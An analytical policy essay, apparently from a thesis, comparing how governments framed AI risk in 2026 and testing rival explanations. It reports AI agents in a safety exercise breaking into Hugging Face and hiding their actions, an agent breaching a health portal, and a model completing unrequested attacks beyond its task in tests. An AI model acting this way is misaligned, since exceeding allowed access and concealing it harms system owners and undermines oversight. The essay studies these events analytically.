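On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own employees, from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic had to turn both models off for all customers to comply. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass something, presumably the models' safeguards.

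This was the biggest sacrifice the American government made over AI all year, since it took a leading American product off the market in the middle of what officials call a race. According to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, no government had forced the withdrawal of such a model before. Two weeks later, officials let a limited group of American partners use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group and agreed to let the government vet its partners one by one.

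Officials who make a sacrifice like this probably believe what they say about danger, but two other explanations are possible. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and may have wanted to punish it. But OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's contract terms, also faced restrictions, so punishment can't be the whole explanation. Officials may also have wanted a say over who gets new models. Critics called the result a de facto licensing scheme, weeks after Trump had ruled one out.

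Even if the alarm was sincere, it was about foreigners. The directive would have let American citizens keep using both models if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality. Excluding only foreigners makes sense if AI is a weapon that enemies might get hold of, but it would make very little sense as a response to a model that might act against its users.

### The CIA director's comparison

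On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would not be out of place to call the newest models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". AFP, in a report carried by the Straits Times, interpreted this as a tacit defence of the restrictions. He also described a reorganisation of the CIA around cybersecurity, with "a sword" and "a shield", and accused adversaries of trying to steal and manipulate American technology.

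An intelligence chief who uses this comparison is making a strong claim about how much damage AI could do. A reorganisation is better evidence than a phrase that beliefs have changed, because it moves people and money. Yet by Ratcliffe's own account, his priorities had not changed. He said tracking new technologies had been his top priority, equal with China, since he took office eighteen months earlier.

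DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, reports that Ratcliffe said in the same speech that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" and had to be aggressive. An official can consistently call AI a nuclear weapon and want more of it, since governments have usually wanted more nuclear weapons. It is harder to believe that Ratcliffe was thinking of a weapon that might go off by itself. He was also speaking at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, which that day announced a billion dollars in credits for American intelligence agencies, and the audience probably did not expect a warning against buying Amazon's products.

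Ratcliffe may therefore have raised his estimate of the harm without changing his mind about the cause. In Nye's terms this is closer to simple learning, because the goal was still to stay ahead of China and keep it away from American technology.

### The July break-in

During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to hide what they had done, according to the Reuters account in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

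Until then, officials had encountered this kind of event mostly in laboratory reports and in exercises such as RAND's simulated attack on Los Angeles, where players asked early on whether China was responsible. In July the attackers were an American company's own test agents, and no foreign state had sent them.

The break-in was small by the standards of that exercise, since nobody died. Like the nuclear near-accidents that Sagan studied, it could be read as a warning or as proof that people can contain the damage. The clearest public response from the executive branch came about two months later from the Treasury, in talks with China.

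### The appeal to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing. This was an unusual case for the theory of outside persuasion, because the people asking for restraint stood to make money from faster progress.

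Trump rejected the idea within two days. Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that he thought no other guardrail was necessary. Later that month a senior Pentagon official called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament". These statements suggest neither the break-in nor the companies' appeal had changed the belief that falling behind is the greater danger.

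Yet on 29 September Trump signed an accord with six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but its measures apply to what American companies do with their own systems. The inclusion of an outside auditor suggests that Trump recognised dangers other than foreign theft.

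The next day Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a reprint of an Epoch Times report. A new command would redirect far more people and money than a voluntary accord. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in military AI, but neither had passed by late November.

In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was by then Director of National Intelligence (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Tulsi Gabbard, who had warned the Senate about autonomous machines in March, no longer held the post. Levy had this kind of turnover in mind. If Clayton's office describes AI differently in its next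 assessment, the reason may be the new director rather than anything his analysts learned from the events of July.

The appointment makes one official responsible for the subject, a reasonable sign that the president takes it seriously. But the intelligence director's staff are used to watching foreign governments. Clayton's force would be better evidence that officials' view of the risk had changed if it also had the power and the engineers to investigate an accident at an American company.

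### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The diplomatic record is the best evidence that officials had started to worry about systems acting on their own. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups, according to an Arabic-language news report, Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The report lists these two risks separately, a distinction Trump had not drawn in his June executive order.

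On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). It was the first under their trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but Arab48 noted that the White House had not specified who would run it or which incidents would qualify.

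Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold. Until they do, American officials may be unable to tell their Chinese counterparts about an incident because no company has reported it to them.

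The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to tell each other about accidental or unauthorised nuclear incidents, yet they remained each other's main enemy. An incident channel therefore shows that both governments think accidents can happen, but it is little evidence of whether they fear accidents more than they fear each other. Either government can also decline to use a channel. After an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

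The new name for the technology is even weaker evidence. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump applies the term to AI in general. Counting the word in later American documents will therefore be a very misleading way to measure official alarm.

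### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying the dialogue had already begun. He planned to advance it in Shenzhen but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

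Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific governments. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version covers a drone picking a target, but the second might cover only the decision to start a large operation.

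If both governments meant it, the understanding would go well beyond the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. This general statement doesn't confirm a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

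It is also unclear whether the round of talks the White House had promised by November took place as planned. The two presidents certainly discussed AI. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, their meeting lasted about an hour and also had to cover trade and Iran, which made it a poor setting for comparing methods of testing models. According to the same report, they were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

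Competition continued in the same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI and still win the race. He answered that the two matters were separate and added that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, according to Frudd. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Perhaps Bessent meant only deliberate attacks, but four months after the break-in he spoke of AI attacks as if they all came from a rival's models.

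Trump's language had softened since September. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", and VOA quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good". His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections and he wanted good relations with Xi, so he had reasons unrelated to AI to sound more cooperative.

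### Reactions in China, Britain and Russia

China's leaders said little new about AI risk in 2026. Xi had asked for controllable AI since 2018, and in 2024 Chinese standards writers had warned about systems that seek power. China's new willingness to discuss the subject with Washington may instead reflect a wish to contain the dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warmth in Shenzhen as possibly his best strategy for keeping that dispute from getting worse. Beijing also placed the AI dialogue under trade negotiations, where its officials could raise chip controls. None of this shows what the Ministry of State Security or the armed forces concluded from the July break-in.

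The UK's AI Security Institute produced some of the year's most relevant measurements when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, without OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. Such a test measures both hacking skill and whether a model goes beyond its instructions. But the institute had already tested whether models could copy themselves, so the work extends what its staff already believed. Ministers changed their position less, and the government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced models. A parliamentary committee called for one a week later.

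Russia was mostly a spectator. Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the day of their talks, but Bessent described the understanding on military AI as one between the United States and China. Sputnik's report on the new dialogue quoted Bessent but no Russian official. One might have expected a government that felt threatened by uncontrolled AI, or left out of the rules for it, to say so. Moscow may have done so privately, or been too occupied with its war.

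### Whether the incidents became a cyber problem

One interpretation of the period is that American agencies treated a new kind of danger as a cyber security problem. The June order measures danger by hacking ability, the CIA reorganised around cyber security, and even the experts who discussed the incident channel described its likely trigger as unauthorised access to a computer. The nuclear planners Lynn Eden studied kept counting blast damage because they could quantify it. Similarly, the NSA may soon have a measure of hacking ability, but nobody has a comparable measure of a model's tendency to disobey.

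The cyber frame is useful up to a point. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from both criminals and runaway agents, and staff who can trace an intrusion can trace one by an AI. The frame fails when investigators look for the person responsible and when the government tries to deter future intrusions, because the threat of prison does not deter an agent. Prosecutors can charge someone who sends an agent to steal data, but they would find it much harder to charge anyone when an agent went beyond a legitimate test.

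Several pieces of evidence don't fit this interpretation. Bessent listed uncontrolled agents separately from hackers. In his June memorandum, Trump asked for systems whose internal behaviour people can shape, which a firewall cannot provide. The White House accord covers controls inside AI companies. The understanding on military AI concerns decisions to use force rather than computer intrusion.

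Most of these are statements or voluntary commitments, whereas the cyber measures came with authorities, deadlines and staff. The difference suggests officials recognised loss of control as a subject but had not yet organised anyone to deal with it. New institutions may also just take time to set up, since the Shenzhen meeting came only four months after the July break-in. The next annual threat assessment, due in early 2027, will be a better test. It will show whether the agencies give uncontrolled AI its own warning signs, apart from the section on cyber threats, which they didn't do in March 2026.

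### What drove the American response

The strongest American measures came in June, after a company had shown what its model could do but before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If incidents drove policy, those measures should have followed the attack. Officials reacted fastest to an ability that an enemy might use. This suggests that rivalry shaped policy more than incidents did, as do the restriction on foreigners and the November rules on chips.

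Companies influenced policy mostly when they wanted less government involvement. The early-access period fell from 90 days to 30 after some in the industry had asked for 14. When the heads of the leading laboratories asked for a slower pace in September, Trump refused and later gave them a voluntary accord. Some outsiders had meanwhile become more alarmed. Alexandr Wang, who in 2025 had helped write a strategy for AI modelled on nuclear deterrence, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, used his essay to call for a pause. Neither was in a position to change the administration's policy.

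Trump's preferences explain much of what the measures had in common. He ruled out licensing in June, chose a voluntary accord in September and spoke of moderate regulation in November. The main exception is the compulsory withdrawal of Anthropic's models, and its justification was a foreign threat.

The president and the rival were the same throughout these eight months, so neither can explain why policy changed when it did. The changes were in what the models could do and had done. Mythos and the July break-in are therefore the most likely reasons that officials acted at all, while rivalry and the president's wishes better explain why they mostly chose to keep foreigners out, repair software and let the companies regulate themselves.

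## Which explanation fits the differences between countries

The events of 2026 are mostly evidence about how one government changed. To explain why Washington, Beijing, London and Moscow describe the danger differently, researchers have to compare them, ideally using the same kind of document from the same years. Several teams have tried this, but most studied how armed forces hope to use AI, and only a few looked at anything close to catastrophe.

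### Comparisons of military thinking

Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability*, read official American statements on military AI from 2014 to 2023 and Russian ones from 2017 to 2023. They concluded that each side had based its sense of threat on what it thought the other was doing with AI. In their view, the danger depends both on what the technology can do and on what officials believe about it and about each other's intentions.

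A theory of rivalry would predict the same result, since in a security dilemma each side sees the other's programme as a threat. The study is also dated, since it was published in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. It concerns whether AI gives nuclear powers reasons to fight, so it has little bearing on whether officials fear that AI could escape control.

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian military debates from January 2014 to October 2024, using journals, books and newspapers. It groups what the writers said about AI by theme, then reduces the themes to seven Russian assumptions and six Chinese ones. Writers in both countries expected AI to speed up command, fill the battlefield with autonomous weapons and give an advantage to whoever mastered it first. They also feared falling behind the United States.

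The Chinese writers were more hopeful. Many thought AI could take their armed forces from trailing to leading. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng expected AI to do routine staff work first, then control drones in combat with less and less supervision, and finally command whole formations and plan its own operations. They called this last stage maturity, though an AI safety researcher might call it a loss of control. Russian writers treated AI more as an addition to familiar weapons, and worried that it could help an enemy destroy Russia's nuclear forces or its leadership.

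This is the most useful of the military comparisons because it covers the same years and roughly the same kind of writer in both countries. But Puranen and Kukkola caution that Russian theorists' ideas often differ from what the defence ministry plans and buys.

Anak Aman, Roslam and Krisnan (2025), in *Strategic Convergence of East and West*, reported that the American and Chinese armed forces are moving towards similar doctrines for AI despite their different values. They drew on official papers, think-tank reports, academic articles and news, and interpreted them using realism, strategic culture and security dilemma theory together. Because rivalry can explain any similarity between the two countries and culture can explain any difference, no result could have counted against either explanation.

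### Comparisons of AI risk

Two studies come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by American and Chinese policymakers and prominent experts, and found people in both countries who warned that AI might escape human control or improve itself explosively. However, they searched only for statements that acknowledged such risks, so they could not say how common the worry was. Most of the people they quoted were scientists, company heads or legislators, and all spoke before Trump returned to office.

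Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies, read them in the original languages and coded 430 passages by type of risk. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country's institutions say at home. They found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy; both sides worried, for example, about unreliable and opaque systems. Since the sample excluded international declarations, diplomatic politeness can't explain all of the agreement between the two countries.

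The main exception concerns models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about these dangers, but much more discussion of them in American documents. The American passages came largely from the executive branch, and Biden's 2023 executive order was a major source. Trump has since revoked that order, so repeating the study with current documents might show a smaller gap.

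Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that governments use the same words for different things. They studied official American, Chinese and European Union texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appear close to "safety". The score for two words x and y is log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] divided by −log p(x,y), where p is the share of 15-word stretches of text that contain the word or the pair. It is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 for words that always appear together.

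In the European texts, the word closest to "safety" was "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), and in the Chinese texts the word closest to *anquan* was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that Europeans regulate AI as a product that might injure people, Americans as a machine that might fail, and the Chinese as something that might disturb social order.

The American result is much weaker than it looks, because the score seems to depend on a single use of "robustness" that happened to be near "safety". The word appears in only 15 windows, and a 15-word window that moves along one word at a time passes over each word 15 times. "Health" appears in 975 windows, so the European result is sounder. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, which corresponds to about nine uses.

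Guo and Zhang also say that if governments are regulating different things, they can't be competing over a single asset, as realists assume they are. This doesn't follow, because two governments can regulate chatbots quite differently and still compete for the same chips and military advantage. The texts Guo and Zhang analyzed were about civilian regulation, where one would expect to see less of this rivalry.

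### Statements for foreign readers

Some differences between countries may arise because governments write their statements for different readers. After one meeting between Russian and Chinese officials, Moscow's statement described close agreement on autonomous weapons. Beijing's mentioned AI alongside outer space and biosecurity but not its military use, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on 'military use of artificial intelligence'*. Someone who read only these statements could easily conclude that the two governments had different concerns.

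The Chinese standards committee TC260 shows how hard it is to judge sincerity. In a standard from early 2024, it told Chinese companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The standard also mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues report that the committee removed the mention of them from a later draft. The framework it published that September covered such weapons and loss of control at greater length, perhaps partly for foreign readers. But the committee had already warned domestic companies about self-copying models, and those companies did not need diplomatic reassurance.

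Differences within a country can also be larger than those between countries. The American practitioners in the 2026 survey gave very different estimates of the chance of losing control of AI. If Chinese officials disagree as widely, comparing the two governments' documents could miss most of the disagreement.

### Predictions for three pairs of cases

Another way to test the five explanations is to compare cases that are alike in some ways but not others. The table lists the prediction I would draw from each explanation.

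| Explanation | US before and after January 2025 | US and Britain | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic culture | Basic beliefs stay the same | No clear prediction | Russians theorise most boldly about a military revolution |
| Socialisation | Gradual change as staff turn over | Officials think alike | Chinese civilians say more about loss of control, after more contact with Western researchers |
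| Rivalry | Change only if the American lead changes | Americans stress winning; the British stress misuse and loss of control | Chinese see a chance to overtake; Russians see a threat and want rules |
| Agencies and leaders | Fast change in whatever the president controls | Armed forces sound alike; the gap changes when leaders do | Military journals sound alike |
| Outside persuasion | Change as new advisers replace old ones | Agreement while both governments hear the same experts | Same as socialisation |

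Anyone who writes such predictions now already knows much of the record, so a failed prediction is more informative than a successful one.

### The United States before and after January 2025

The United States changed its public position on AI within weeks of Trump replacing Biden, although its history, its main rival and most of its career officials stayed the same. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

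American votes at the United Nations changed too. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. A year later, the United States opposed a new one. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) collects governments' views, and its library record lists China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Israel as contributors, but not the United States.

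Such a fast change fits the prediction about leaders and counts against socialisation. Strategic culture better explains what stayed the same. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that Trump and Biden both restricted China's access to advanced chips, wanted influence over global technical standards and kept some talks with Beijing going. But rivalry also predicts this continuity, so the comparison can't show whether rivalry or strategic culture explains it.

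The release of DeepSeek's R1 that same January complicates the test, because rivalry could also explain the new emphasis on speed if officials thought the American lead had shrunk. But rivalry is less likely to be the main cause, because the Republican Party had already promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, six months before R1. We would also expect a government worried about a shrinking lead to tighten its chip controls. Instead, Trump's officials restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December Trump agreed to let China buy a more powerful one.

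The comparison can't separate Trump's influence from that of the investors who advised him on AI, because he chose them and they arrived with him.

### The United States and Britain

British officials have close ties with American ones, but Britain is far behind the United States in AI. The rivalry explanation correctly predicts the main difference between them, that the British have talked less about winning and more about misuse and loss of control. But Britain was also behind in 2023, when the two governments announced similar AI safety institutes within days of each other. The difference in how they talk about AI grew after Trump took office. Britain's change of government in July 2024 had much less effect. Rivalry may therefore explain how the two countries differ, but the change of president better explains when the difference grew.

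The strongest evidence for socialisation comes from the armed forces, where British and American officers seem to think alike about military AI, though the agencies explanation also predicts this.

The two governments also acted alike at the Paris summit, where both refused to sign the closing declaration, but their reasons seem to have differed. Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation, while the British government said the declaration did not do enough on national security. An analyst who recorded only the refusals would have missed that the two frames were nearly opposite.

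When Britain does follow Washington, it is hard to tell whether its officials have absorbed American views or don't want to annoy an ally they depend on. Britain shares intelligence with the United States and leases the missiles for its nuclear submarines from an American stockpile.

### Britain and France

France helps with this problem because it is similar to Britain in size, wealth and nuclear arsenal, but builds its own missiles and has long insisted on military independence. Neither country is close to leading in AI. If a country's position relative to its rivals determined how its government sees the danger, Britain and France should describe it in much the same way.

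British and French leaders have framed AI risk differently. Sunak opened his 2023 summit with warnings about catastrophe. Emmanuel Macron dropped "safety" from the series' title for the Paris meeting and used the occasion to announce about 109 billion euros of investment in AI. He also signed the declaration that Britain refused, although as host he could hardly have done otherwise.

Outside persuasion explains the difference between Britain and France rather well. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a critic of the AI race, to chair Britain's AI taskforce. The commission that advised the French government in 2024 included Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. The commission warned against excessive pessimism and recommended large investments.

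Strategic culture offers a competing explanation, because a country that prizes independence would want its own AI industry, but so would almost any country with a promising company like Mistral. The leaders' personal views may also have come before the advice they received, since Macron and Sunak both had some choice about whom to consult. Rivalry alone explains this comparison poorly, even though it explained the one between Britain and the United States well.

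### China and Russia

China and Russia both oppose American power, and their military theorists share Marxist roots, but the two countries differ greatly in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, contrasts China's advanced AI industry with Russia's reliance on widely available tools.

The rivalry explanation predicts the difference in mood that Puranen and Kukkola found, because a country close behind the leader can hope to overtake it, while a country far behind has more reason to be afraid. Russian scholars write in *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience* that the Chinese armed forces fear a "generation gap" with American ones and want AI to help close it.

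The strategic culture explanation is most clearly wrong about Russia. If the Soviet taste for grand theory that Adamsky described had lasted, Russian officers should now be the boldest theorists of AI. But Puranen and Kukkola found that Chinese writers were more visionary and that Russians mostly fitted AI into older ideas. A supporter of the theory could say that the Chinese inherited the Soviet habit, or that the war in Ukraine has made Russian officers more practical. Either may be true, but neither was part of the prediction.

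The agencies explanation also fits poorly, since Puranen and Kukkola compared similar military writers and still found a difference. Their sources don't show why Chinese civilian bodies discuss loss of control while Russian ones hardly do. Chinese researchers have met worried Western colleagues more often than Russians have, but China also has companies that build advanced models and might one day lose control of them. The contact and capability explanations therefore both predict that Chinese bodies would discuss loss of control more.

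Russia has opposed new limits on autonomous weapons and voted against both UN resolutions on military AI. This contradicts the other half of the rivalry prediction, that a state far behind should want rules. Its leaders may care more about keeping useful weapons during a war than about slowing the Americans down.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes a more specific prediction about relative power. A nuclear state confident that its weapons would survive a first strike should be less likely to use AI in ways that could speed up a crisis. Russia has a huge nuclear arsenal, but some of its experts worry that AI-enabled drones could attack that arsenal, according to the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. Testing the prediction would require knowing how each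 country uses AI in its nuclear forces, and neither publishes that.

### One vote by nine nuclear powers

On 1 December 2025, governments voted on a UN resolution, proposed by Mexico, on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It called for human control and oversight until countries eliminate those weapons. In the vote, 118 countries were in favour, nine were against and 44 abstained.

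The nuclear powers voted much more as their weapons would predict than as their culture or alliances would. None of them voted in favour, whatever their politics. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted no, and *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. If culture or alliances had determined the result, the United States, Britain and France might have voted together on the opposite side from Russia and North Korea.

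The votes against the resolution are good evidence that states resist rules on weapons they own, but poor evidence about whether they fear AI. The United States, Britain and France had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could agree with that part of the resolution and still object to the UN demanding it, or to the resolution's link with disarmament. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no, though they have no nuclear weapons to protect.

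China's abstention separates it from both Washington and Moscow. The abstention fits both what Chinese diplomats have long said about human control and Johnston's finding that Beijing dislikes being among the few governments that reject a popular agreement. The vote doesn't show which consideration mattered, or whether the Chinese armed forces had any say.

### India and Israel

India has two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, and is well behind China in AI. If rivalry explains how officials see AI risk, Indian officials should fear Chinese military AI and avoid rules that would stop India from catching up. India's tradition of staying out of great-power blocs also suggests that it would avoid such rules, so both explanations predict caution about them.

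Indian officials have been cautious. They did not endorse the outcome of a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, and *AI in Warfare*, from the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, describes this as a "wait and watch" approach. India's abstention a year later looks similar. Pakistan also abstained, although it has a different strategic tradition and has spent long periods allied with the United States. This slightly favours explaining India's caution by its position rather than its culture.

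India's submission to the UN on military AI, *AI in the military domain*, begins instead with AI's potential to reduce poverty. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, George (2025), speaking for India at the Security Council, started with economic growth. Both statements come from a government that wants to speak for developing countries, and they reveal little about what Indian generals tell ministers about China.

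Israeli forces used AI to help select targets in Gaza before most armies had tried anything similar in a major war. The habit of improvisation that Adamsky saw in Israeli officers could explain this decision. The urgent needs of a war could also explain it, as with the guided weapons of 1982, so Israel may be no better as a test of culture.
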